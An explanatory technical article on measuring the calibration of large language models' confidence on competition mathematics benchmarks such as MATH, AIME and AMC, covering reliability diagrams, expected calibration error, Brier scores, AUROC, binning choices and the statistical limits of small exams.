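# Reliability diagrams and overconfidence in large language models solving competition mathematics problems

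## Competition problems, answers and confidence

A reliability diagram plots how often predictions come true against how confident the predictor was. Machine-learning researchers use these diagrams to check whether the confidence attached to a large language model's answers matches their accuracy. Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that an answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

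Much of this research uses problems from mathematics competitions. These problems are difficult enough that most models get some wrong, and they usually have a short final answer that a program can check.

### The tests

MATH is the oldest of the standard tests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them, and sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. For a rough human comparison, they gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model they tried solved 6.9% of the test problems, and they estimated from the trend that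 a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%.

Many papers now use only a tenth of the test problems, a subset called MATH-500. It dates from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 problems out of the test set to get more training material and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation.

By early 2024, GPT-4 could solve 84.3% of MATH with suitable prompting, so He, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a harder benchmark, *OlympiadBench*. It has 8,476 problems in English and Chinese, 6,142 of them in mathematics and the rest in physics, and more than half include an image. Despite the name, 4,009 of the mathematics problems are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam. About a fifth of all the problems require a proof, and most of the others have a number, an expression, an equation, a tuple or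 an interval as the answer. An accuracy figure for OlympiadBench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of it the researchers used.

The remaining tests are real exams. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are the first contests in the series that selects the United States olympiad team. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs these contests, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to the next one, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). An AIME paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Each year has two papers, AIME I and AIME II. A student may sit only one, but researchers combine them, so "AIME 2025" in a paper on language models usually means 30 problems. The AMC sets are slightly larger. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 46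 AMC problems from 2023 and 45 from 2024.

AIME problems generally get harder as the exam goes on, and the first few are at about AMC 12 level, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* page. Unlike the AIME, the AMC has answer choices and gives some credit for a blank, according to Axiom Academy's *AIME Format & Scoring* lesson. A blind guess on the AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so a correct answer is almost never luck.

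### Checking an answer

Since MATH, models have conventionally put their final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame, so that a grading program can find it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the contents with the reference answer as text, after applying a few rules that ignored spaces and treated 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Newer checkers do some algebra. The OlympiadBench program subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the result is zero, and it accepts numbers that differ by less than 10⁻⁸.

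On a 30-problem exam, even a rare marking error noticeably changes the score. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new competitions as they come out, therefore uses both a program and a second language model to check each answer, and the researchers read the answer if the two disagree. For *AMO-Bench*, An, Cai and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 original problems of at least olympiad difficulty, checked 1,000 marked responses by hand, and found that similarly careful marking was right for 99.2% of them. Marking is easier still when the answers are integers from 0 to 999.

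The checker does not assess the model's reasoning, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer passes, as Lightman and colleagues note. In nearly all the calibration literature, then, "correct" means that the final answer matches the reference answer.

That notion of correctness is limited but very convenient. Measuring calibration means comparing confidence with the frequency of correct answers, which requires marking hundreds or thousands of answers right or wrong. Fan and colleagues sample four answers to each MATH-500 problem and eight to each AIME problem, giving 2,000 and 240 answers per model, and no one has to read them to grade them.

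Proofs cannot be marked this way. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, the round after the AIME, consists of six proof questions over nine hours. To mark models on it, Balunovic and colleagues had experts draw up a scheme with points for partial progress, and two judges graded each solution independently. This is slow, and it produces a score instead of a verdict of right or wrong, so if a proof earns half the marks, it is unclear what a confidence of 0.8 in it should have meant. A computer can check every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which avoids the problem, but contestants and most chatbots write in prose. Researchers are still training models to mark prose proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one that labels each step correct or incorrect. Its test set has 200 theorems, half of them with an incorrect proof.

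### How a model produces a solution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then uses these probabilities to draw one at random, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same problem can therefore follow different steps and reach different answers.

The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where score is the model's raw score for that token and T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, and 4.2 times as likely at 0.7. Near zero, the software almost always draws the highest-scoring token. Fan and colleagues evaluate at 0.7, and An and colleagues use 1.0 for reasoning models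 and 0.7 for others.

A model normally writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse when they wrote a solution before answering, but current models depend on writing out their working. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting wrote about 7,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025 and about 37,000 on AMO-Bench. An and colleagues found that accuracy on AMO-Bench rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the output length.

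Because the result of a single run depends partly on chance, researchers sample several solutions per problem (four in MathArena, 32 in AMO-Bench) and report the average accuracy. This average differs from the share of problems that a model solves at least once. GPT-5 averaged 52.4% on AMO-Bench, while the top models solved more than 70% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Average accuracy also differs from the accuracy of a majority vote, in which the most common answer among the samples counts as the model's answer.

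### Kinds of model

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may continue the text of a problem instead of solving it. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of requests and good responses, and often on people's preferences between responses. Reasoning models go through another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and a checker grades its answers. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence.

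GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer as (r − m)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three answers out of eight are right, the right ones score about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

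Fan and colleagues label Qwen3-8B "Base" in their tables, as do Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They mean that it has not yet had *their* extra training. The label can mislead because Alibaba had already trained this 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and to reason, so "starting model" is a safer name.

### One answer, two confidences

One problem in the style of an early AIME question is to count the integers n from 1 to 840 for which n² − n is divisible by 60. The answer is 112, because eight of the 60 possible remainders modulo 60 satisfy the condition and the range contains 14 cycles of 60. A tempting mistake is to count only the cases where n or n − 1 is a multiple of 60, which gives 28.

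Suppose a model works through this, boxes 112, and writes "0.9" when the user asks for its confidence. The 0.9 is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. Fan and colleagues instruct the model to solve the problem, point out which steps could be wrong, and then give the probability that its final answer is correct, as a decimal between 0 and 1.

Suppose a researcher ignores what the model wrote and runs the problem 20 times. Eleven solutions end in 112, six in 28 and three in other numbers. The share that agrees on 112 is 11/20, or 0.55. This is a derived confidence, because the researcher computed it from the model's behaviour. There are other ways to derive confidence. Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and other researchers train a small predictor on the model's internal states.

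The same answer has a stated confidence of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.55 derived from agreement among the samples. Judging which method is better takes many answers. This answer is right, but if 11 of the samples had given 28, the agreement would still have been 0.55 and the answer would have been wrong. If the model states 0.9 for a hundred answers with agreement of around 0.55, and 70 of them are correct, its stated confidence was 20 points too high and its derived confidence about 15 points too low. A reliability diagram shows these gaps for every level of confidence.

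### Why the match matters

Confidence helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, check it or do without it. Suppose accepting a correct answer gains the user one point and accepting a wrong one loses four. Accepting an answer then raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. If the model's confidence is accurate, the user should accept an answer at 0.9, but at 0.55 should check it or ask someone else.

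The same holds for deciding how much computing to spend. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, work out how many solutions one must sample to have at least one correct with probability C, if each is correct with probability p. The number is log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up. For a 99% chance, p = 0.9 calls for two samples and p = 0.55 for six. Someone who believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.55 will stop after two, and the real chance of having a correct solution among them is about 80%. (One still has to recognise the correct one, which the formula takes for granted.)

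Choosing the best of several solutions doesn't require calibrated confidence, as Park and colleagues point out, only higher numbers for better solutions. Stated confidence can also fail at this. Fan and colleagues pooled the answers of the starting Qwen3-8B on their mathematics sets and kept the half with the highest stated confidence. Of those, 71% were correct, only slightly more than the 67% when they kept nine tenths of the answers.

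### Where accuracy stands

The strongest models now answer nearly every problem on these exams correctly. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page, which collects scores from elsewhere, listed 35 models in November 2026. Their scores ranged from 29.3% to 99.2%, and the top score is equivalent to one wrong answer in four attempts at the 30 problems. Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026), since archived, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April with 98.1% and at least seven other models above 95%. Balunovic and colleagues put the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4% on the AIME in 2025. They also found strong signs that models had seen the AIME 2024 problems in training, so scores on that year's exam overstate the models' ability.

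Most calibration studies use much weaker models because researchers need to read a model's probabilities and often to retrain it, which requires an open model small enough to run on modest hardware. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off, before and after Ma and colleagues trained it with GRPO.

| Test | Starting model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
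| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% |

For OlympiadBench, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives about 61% both before and after RLVR. Results also vary with model size. Across the seven mathematics sets of Fan and colleagues, the starting Qwen3 models average 27% at 1.7 billion parameters, 43% at 4 billion and 44% at 8 billion.

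Open models can do far better than this. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to run code as it reasons, and it scored 90.6% on AIME 2024 and 86.4% on AIME 2025. But a model that rarely makes mistakes provides few errors to plot in a reliability diagram, so the published diagrams come mostly from models that still get a substantial share of AIME problems wrong.

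## How a reliability diagram is built and read

A model is perfectly calibrated on a test if, for every confidence c that occurs among its answers,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among its answers with confidence c, the share that are correct is c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this definition for image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Competition problems have no such list, but the definition still applies because it needs only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. It applies to both stated and derived confidence because it doesn't depend on where the number came from.

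The probability is over both the choice of problem and the randomness in sampling the model's answer, so calibration depends on the test as well as the model. If the starting Qwen3-8B gave every answer a confidence of 0.85, it would be almost perfectly calibrated on MATH-500, where its accuracy is 84.7%, but overconfident by 65 percentage points on AIME 2025, where its accuracy is 20.0%.

Reliability diagrams come from meteorology. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace them to tables of rain forecasts from 1920, which later authors turned into plots. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster well-calibrated if it rains on a fraction x of the days for which the forecast was x. Guo and colleagues later made the diagrams popular in machine learning. They compared a five-layer neural network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network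 on photographs from 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

### Building the diagram

To build a reliability diagram, the researcher records the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ for each answer i, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

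The researcher then divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. Guo and colleagues use M bins of equal width and put a value exactly on an edge into the lower bin. For each bin, the researcher plots the accuracy of its answers on the vertical axis against their mean confidence on the horizontal axis. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is drawn for comparison. Many papers draw a bar over each bin instead of a point. Some use the bin's midpoint instead of the mean confidence, which is less exact if the answers cluster near one edge.

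In an invented example, a model answers 100 problems, each with a confidence of 0.55, 0.85 or 0.95. With ten bins of width 0.1, three bins contain answers.

| Bin | Answers | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.45 | +0.40 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 70 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| All | 100 | 57 | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.32 |

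A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and its vertical distance from the diagonal is the size of the error. The points at 0.85 and 0.95 are far below the line. The point at 0.55 is slightly above it, so those answers are underconfident. There are only ten of them, though, and one more mistake would have put the point below the line.

As confidence rises, accuracy goes from 0.60 to 0.45 and back to 0.60, which is close to a horizontal line. The model is right about as often when its confidence is 0.55 as when it is 0.95, so subtracting a constant from every confidence value would not correct the overconfidence. That correction would work if accuracy rose steadily with confidence but stayed 30 points below the diagonal, because a user could then subtract 0.3 from each value.

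A point's position doesn't show how many answers it represents, as Guo and colleagues warn. Without the counts, a reader of this diagram would give the 10 answers at 0.55 as much attention as the 70 at 0.95. For this reason, forecasters have traditionally drawn a histogram of the forecasts under the diagram. Ma and colleagues instead use darker bars for bins that hold more answers.

### Reducing the diagram to a number

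The simplest summary is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 0.89 − 0.57 = 0.32, and the positive sign means overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the size of the gap over the bins, with each bin counting in proportion to its answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. The example gives 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.33.

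ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them mathematical, and had each model state its confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, and its signed gap was negative on all four types of question, meaning that it was underconfident on each.

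Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.40. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. But it depends on one bin, however few answers that bin contains. If the model gave one more answer, a wrong one with confidence 0.75, the maximum would rise from 0.40 to 0.75 while ECE stayed at 0.33. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves the measure out of its evaluation because of this sensitivity.

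Ma and colleagues add positive calibration error, which is the ECE sum restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the example, this excludes the ten underconfident answers and leaves 0.245 + 0.08 = 0.325. They use it because rising accuracy alone can lower ECE during training. But positive calibration error has the same weakness. If training raised the number of correct answers in the top bin from 42 to 56 and left confidence unchanged, both measures would fall by 0.14.

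These quantities are closely related, which is useful for reading papers that report only some of them. Call the overconfident part of the ECE sum P and the underconfident part N. Then

ECE = P + N, and mean confidence − accuracy = P − N.

When no bin is underconfident, N is zero, and ECE is just mean confidence minus accuracy. Otherwise ECE is larger than the signed gap, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence. In the example the limit is 0.57 + 0.33 = 0.90, and the true value is 0.89. A paper that also gives P lets the reader work out the mean confidence exactly, as accuracy + 2P − ECE. (All this assumes that the authors used each bin's mean confidence, not its midpoint.)

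For instance, Ma and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.435 for the starting Qwen3-8B on their five mathematics tests, where its accuracy averages 49%. Its mean confidence, averaged in the same way, was therefore at most about 0.92.

### How a low ECE can mislead

Suppose another model also gets 57 of the 100 problems right, but gives every answer a confidence of 0.57. Its diagram has one point, on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0. But its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would accept none, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all 100, including the 43 wrong ones.

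DeGroot and Fienberg call a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day "well-calibrated but clearly useless". The same problem arises in research on language models. Anyone who measures a model's accuracy on some practice problems, then assigns that number to every answer on similar problems as its confidence, will get an ECE near zero and can beat far more informative methods in a table ranked by ECE. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that calibration scores shouldn't be used to identify expertise at all, since a forecaster can always make them arbitrarily small.

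Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.82, of which 48 are correct, and another 50 have confidence 0.98, of which 42 are correct. The answers at 0.82 are underconfident by 14 points, and those at 0.98 are overconfident by 14 points. With five equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. With ten, the two groups fall in separate bins, and ECE is 0.14.

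Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that for any set of bins, errors can cancel so that the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. They also found cancellation in an image classifier they had recalibrated, whose measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins do not always help, though, because errors on easy and hard problems with the same confidence can still cancel.

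If a model's confidence is always between 0.9 and 1, a ten-bin diagram has only one point, whose coordinates are the mean confidence and the accuracy. ECE is then the absolute difference between these two averages, and the diagram adds little to them. This is common with stated confidence, because language models tend to state a few high values, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found.

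### What the Brier score and AUROC add

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A correct answer with confidence 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. In the 100-answer example, the sum is 35.95, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.36. The 28 wrong answers at 0.95 account for 70% of the sum.

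Squaring matters. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model gives it confidence c. The expected contribution is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. The model therefore gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The absolute difference |c − y| is not strictly proper. If p is 0.6, its expected value is lowest at c = 1, so training a model on it would make the model overconfident.

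Averaging the same formula over the groups of answers that share a confidence splits the Brier score into two parts. The first, (c − p)², measures calibration. The second, p(1 − p), measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and is low when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. DeGroot and Fienberg call the second part refinement and show that every strictly proper score splits this way.

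For the 100 answers, the calibration term is 0.118 and the refinement term is 0.2415, giving a Brier score of 0.36. The model that always has confidence 0.57 has a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.245, so its Brier score is much better, entirely because of calibration. The original model's three confidence levels lower its refinement term by only 0.004.

A Brier score also depends on how many answers are correct. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy a scores a(1 − a), which is 0.245 at 57%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 90%. If a model's scores on MATH-500 and the AIME differ, the lower score therefore doesn't show that its confidence is a better guide to correctness on that test. It is fairer to compare each score with the constant score at the same accuracy. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251 at an accuracy of 57.8%, slightly worse than the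 0.244 it would have scored by giving a confidence of 0.578 every time.

Comparing a Brier score with the score for constant confidence matters even when two models take the same test. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, but Claude answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7%. If each model had always given its own accuracy as its confidence, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143, so Claude's actual confidence improved on the constant by about twice as much. Claude also had a lower ECE, at 0.069 against 0.086.

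The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

The 100 answers contain 57 × 43 = 2,451 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 666 of them, the wrong one in 486, and the two are equal in 1,299. AUROC is (666 + 1,299/2)/2,451, or 0.54, which is barely better than chance. For the constant model every pair is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5.

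AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged. A model with confidence 0.99 in every correct answer and 0.98 in every wrong one has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration.

| Model (all with 57% accuracy) | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-answer example | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Always 0.57 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
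| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.42 | 0.41 | 1 |

The model in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but it is the only one whose confidence scores a user could use to decide which answers to accept, once the user has learned that 0.98 means "wrong". A simple table of corrections fixes bad calibration when discrimination is good, but produces something close to the constant model when discrimination is poor.

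### Choosing the bins

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) reported in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that fifteen bins of equal width were the most common choice at the time. *Confidence Bench* uses ten. The number of bins can greatly change the diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams were drastically different.

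With ten bins, a round confidence such as 0.9 lies exactly on the edge between two bins. The rule of Guo and colleagues groups it with answers at 0.85, while the opposite rule groups it with those at 0.95. Two programs that both use ten bins can therefore produce different diagrams from the same data.

Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where answers are common and wide where they are rare, and no bin is nearly empty. Small samples add error, so binned ECE can be too high as well as too low. Roelofs and colleagues compared equal-mass and equal-width bins by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew, and the estimates from equal-mass bins were closer to the truth. Equal-mass bins also give more consistent comparisons between recalibration methods. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) tested how well the ranking of these methods held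 up as the number of bins changed, and found an average rank correlation of 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins.

These results come from image classifiers, whose confidence can take almost any value. Many answers from a language model may share the same confidence, and equal-mass bins then have to split them arbitrarily. In the 100-answer example, ten equal-mass bins would split the 70 answers at 0.95 into seven groups of ten. If the data file listed correct answers before wrong ones at each level of confidence, four of those groups would be entirely correct and two entirely wrong, and ECE would rise from 0.33 to 0.38 without any change in the model. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found that equal-mass bins remain unstable, typically because of repeated values at the bin edges.

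The obvious remedy is to give each distinct value its own bin, as Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend when there are only a few values. The 100-answer example already does this in effect. The same approach would suit agreement among 20 samples, which can take at most 20 nonzero values.

Dimitriadis and colleagues have a more general solution, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their method starts with a separate group for each distinct confidence value and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls. In the example, accuracy falls from 0.60 at confidence 0.55 to 0.45 at confidence 0.85, so the method pools those 30 answers and gives them an accuracy of 0.50. The accuracy of the 70 answers at confidence 0.95 stays at 0.60. The researcher doesn't choose any bins, so anyone with the same data gets the same diagram.

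Assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises hides any real dip that a reader would want to know about, such as a model being less accurate at 0.85 confidence than at 0.55. Roelofs and colleagues make the same assumption in their method, and argue that it is reasonable for classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to give the correct labels in the training data as high a probability as possible. That argument does not obviously apply to a confidence that a language model writes out as text.

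Kernel smoothing replaces the bins with a moving average. To estimate the accuracy at confidence c, Błasiok and Nakkiran compute

μ(c) = Σ K(c, cᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(c, cᵢ),

where K is a bell curve that gives more weight to answers with confidence near c. Close to 0 and 1, where part of the bell would stick out beyond the axis, they fold it back inside. The result is a continuous curve, whose thickness shows how many answers lie at each point.

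Smoothing avoids the sudden jumps that come with ECE. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of the answers are correct, its ECE is 0. If the confidence of the correct answers then rises to 0.501 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.499, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups. Their accuracies are 1 and 0, so ECE jumps to 0.499. Smooth ECE, the number that goes with the smoothed curve, hardly changes.

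To compute smooth ECE, Błasiok and Nakkiran smooth the differences yᵢ − cᵢ instead of the outcomes, then add up the absolute values of the smoothed differences along the axis. The researcher doesn't choose the width of the bell curve, because the method uses the width that equals the smooth ECE it produces. There is exactly one such width, since more smoothing never raises the smooth ECE.

This rule makes the smoothed diagram least detailed for the most overconfident models, which are the ones a reader may most want to examine. Smooth ECE can't be lower than the size of the signed gap or higher than the ECE with a bin for each distinct value, so for the 100 answers it lies between 0.32 and 0.33. The bell curve is therefore about 0.32 wide, or a third of the axis. At that width the diagram's curve is almost flat at 0.57, and the drop in accuracy at 0.85 disappears.

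Smooth ECE shares some of ordinary ECE's limits. For example, the constant model at 0.57 scores 0 on both. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE plots made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods, because they don't show how much the methods differ in sharpness, which is closely related to refinement. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure, also called smooth ECE, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed width of 0.01, so values of the two measures are not comparable.

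The best way to draw the diagram depends mostly on the kind of confidence. Token probabilities vary continuously, so equal-mass bins or a smoothed curve suit them well. Stated confidence usually takes a handful of round values, so it can be plotted as one point per value, labeled with its count. This loses no information and avoids the need to choose bin edges.

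## How much a 30-problem exam can show

The count beside each point in a reliability diagram matters because a bin's accuracy is only an estimate. If a model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 14 are correct, the accuracy is 0.70. A perfectly calibrated model would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five, so this result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. For an accuracy p among n independent answers, the 95% Wilson interval is

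(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a model gets 14 of the 20 answers in a bin right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 0.48 to 0.85. The data are therefore compatible with perfect calibration at a stated confidence of 0.8, and also with a model that is right half the time. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.05 would take about 320 answers in that bin. The simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) fails in small bins because it gives an interval of zero width when every answer is right, whereas the Wilson interval for six right out of six runs from 0.61 to 1.

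### Why small tests inflate ECE

Noise moves some points up and others down, but ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so the errors don't cancel. If a model gives six problems confidence 0.5 and its true accuracy on them is 0.5, the chance that exactly three answers are right is only 31%. The gap between confidence and observed accuracy is 1/6 with probability 30/64, 1/3 with probability 12/64 and 1/2 with probability 2/64. The bin's average gap is therefore 0.16, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

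Even a perfectly calibrated model can show calibration error on a 30-problem exam by chance. If it gives six answers at each of the confidences 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its expected calibration error (ECE) will average 0.13.

Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated this bias by simulating a million tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 answers and 15 bins. The measured ECE was systematically well above zero. They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When the true gap between confidence and accuracy is large, noise is about as likely to shrink it as to widen it, so the average measurement is nearly right. Small tests therefore understate the difference between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models.

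The bias also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives it for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, and finds that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Training that raises a model's AMC accuracy from 50% to 80% could therefore lower its measured ECE a little without improving its calibration. Spreading answers over more bins increases the bias, so a model with finely varied confidence is at a disadvantage against one that always states 0.9 or 0.95.

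Statisticians can estimate the bias and subtract it, as Kumar et al. do. Ma et al. and Fan et al. both use the uncorrected formula. Averaging the ECEs of separate runs doesn't reduce the bias, since each run's ECE is too high. Pooling the runs' answers before computing ECE does, though by less than one would expect from the number of answers.

### Why repeated samples add so little

Eight solutions to one problem are not like solutions to eight problems. A model that fails a hard geometry problem once will probably fail it again. If a researcher samples k answers to each of n problems, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

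effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same problem. At ρ = 0, every answer counts in full. At ρ = 1, the model either always solves a given problem or never does, and repeats add nothing. For 30 problems and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives:

| Samples per problem | Answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
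| 4 | 120 | 43 |
| 8 | 240 | 46 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 49 |
| No limit | – | 50 |

Ninety problems answered once each would give more information than 30 problems answered any number of times, which is a good reason to pool several years of the AIME.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 128 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem by one model, split into 16 sets of eight. The model's average accuracy was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between sets. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, the standard deviation would have been about 2.9 points. Resampling therefore accounts for roughly half of the variance in outcomes, or (2.0/2.9)², and differences between problems account for the rest, so ρ is about 0.5. The same calculation for the paper's AMC 2023 results gives about 0.8. On other tasks, *How Much Can Repeated Running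 Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item repeatedly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a milder case, in which the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ρ is 1/3. Four samples per problem then halve the variance of the score, and no number of samples can remove more than two thirds of it. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers does not avoid this limit. In one of Miller's examples with true/false questions, a temperature of zero makes the model certain to get each question either right or wrong, which triples the variance that resampling can't remove.

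The formula is an approximation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100. The textbook formula's predictions of the ratios between such standard deviations were off by 13–21%, and a version that accounted for the limited supply of templates and variants was much closer. Using an effective sample size of 46 in the Wilson formula is a further approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out.

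### These 30 problems, or problems like them

How wide an interval should be depends on what it is meant to predict. For a model with 24% accuracy over eight samples of each AIME problem, and a correlation ρ of 0.6 between answers to the same problem, the 95% interval is about ±3 points for its score on another run of the same exam and about ±12 points for its score on a new exam of the same kind. Treating all 240 answers as independent gives ±5 points, which is too wide for the first and too narrow for the second.

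Balunovic and colleagues compute their intervals in this last way, with four answers per problem. To check that four are enough, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from four models and formed 25 separate scores for each model. Each model's scores varied little, but they all came from the same problems, so the check doesn't measure how much scores would change on a new exam.

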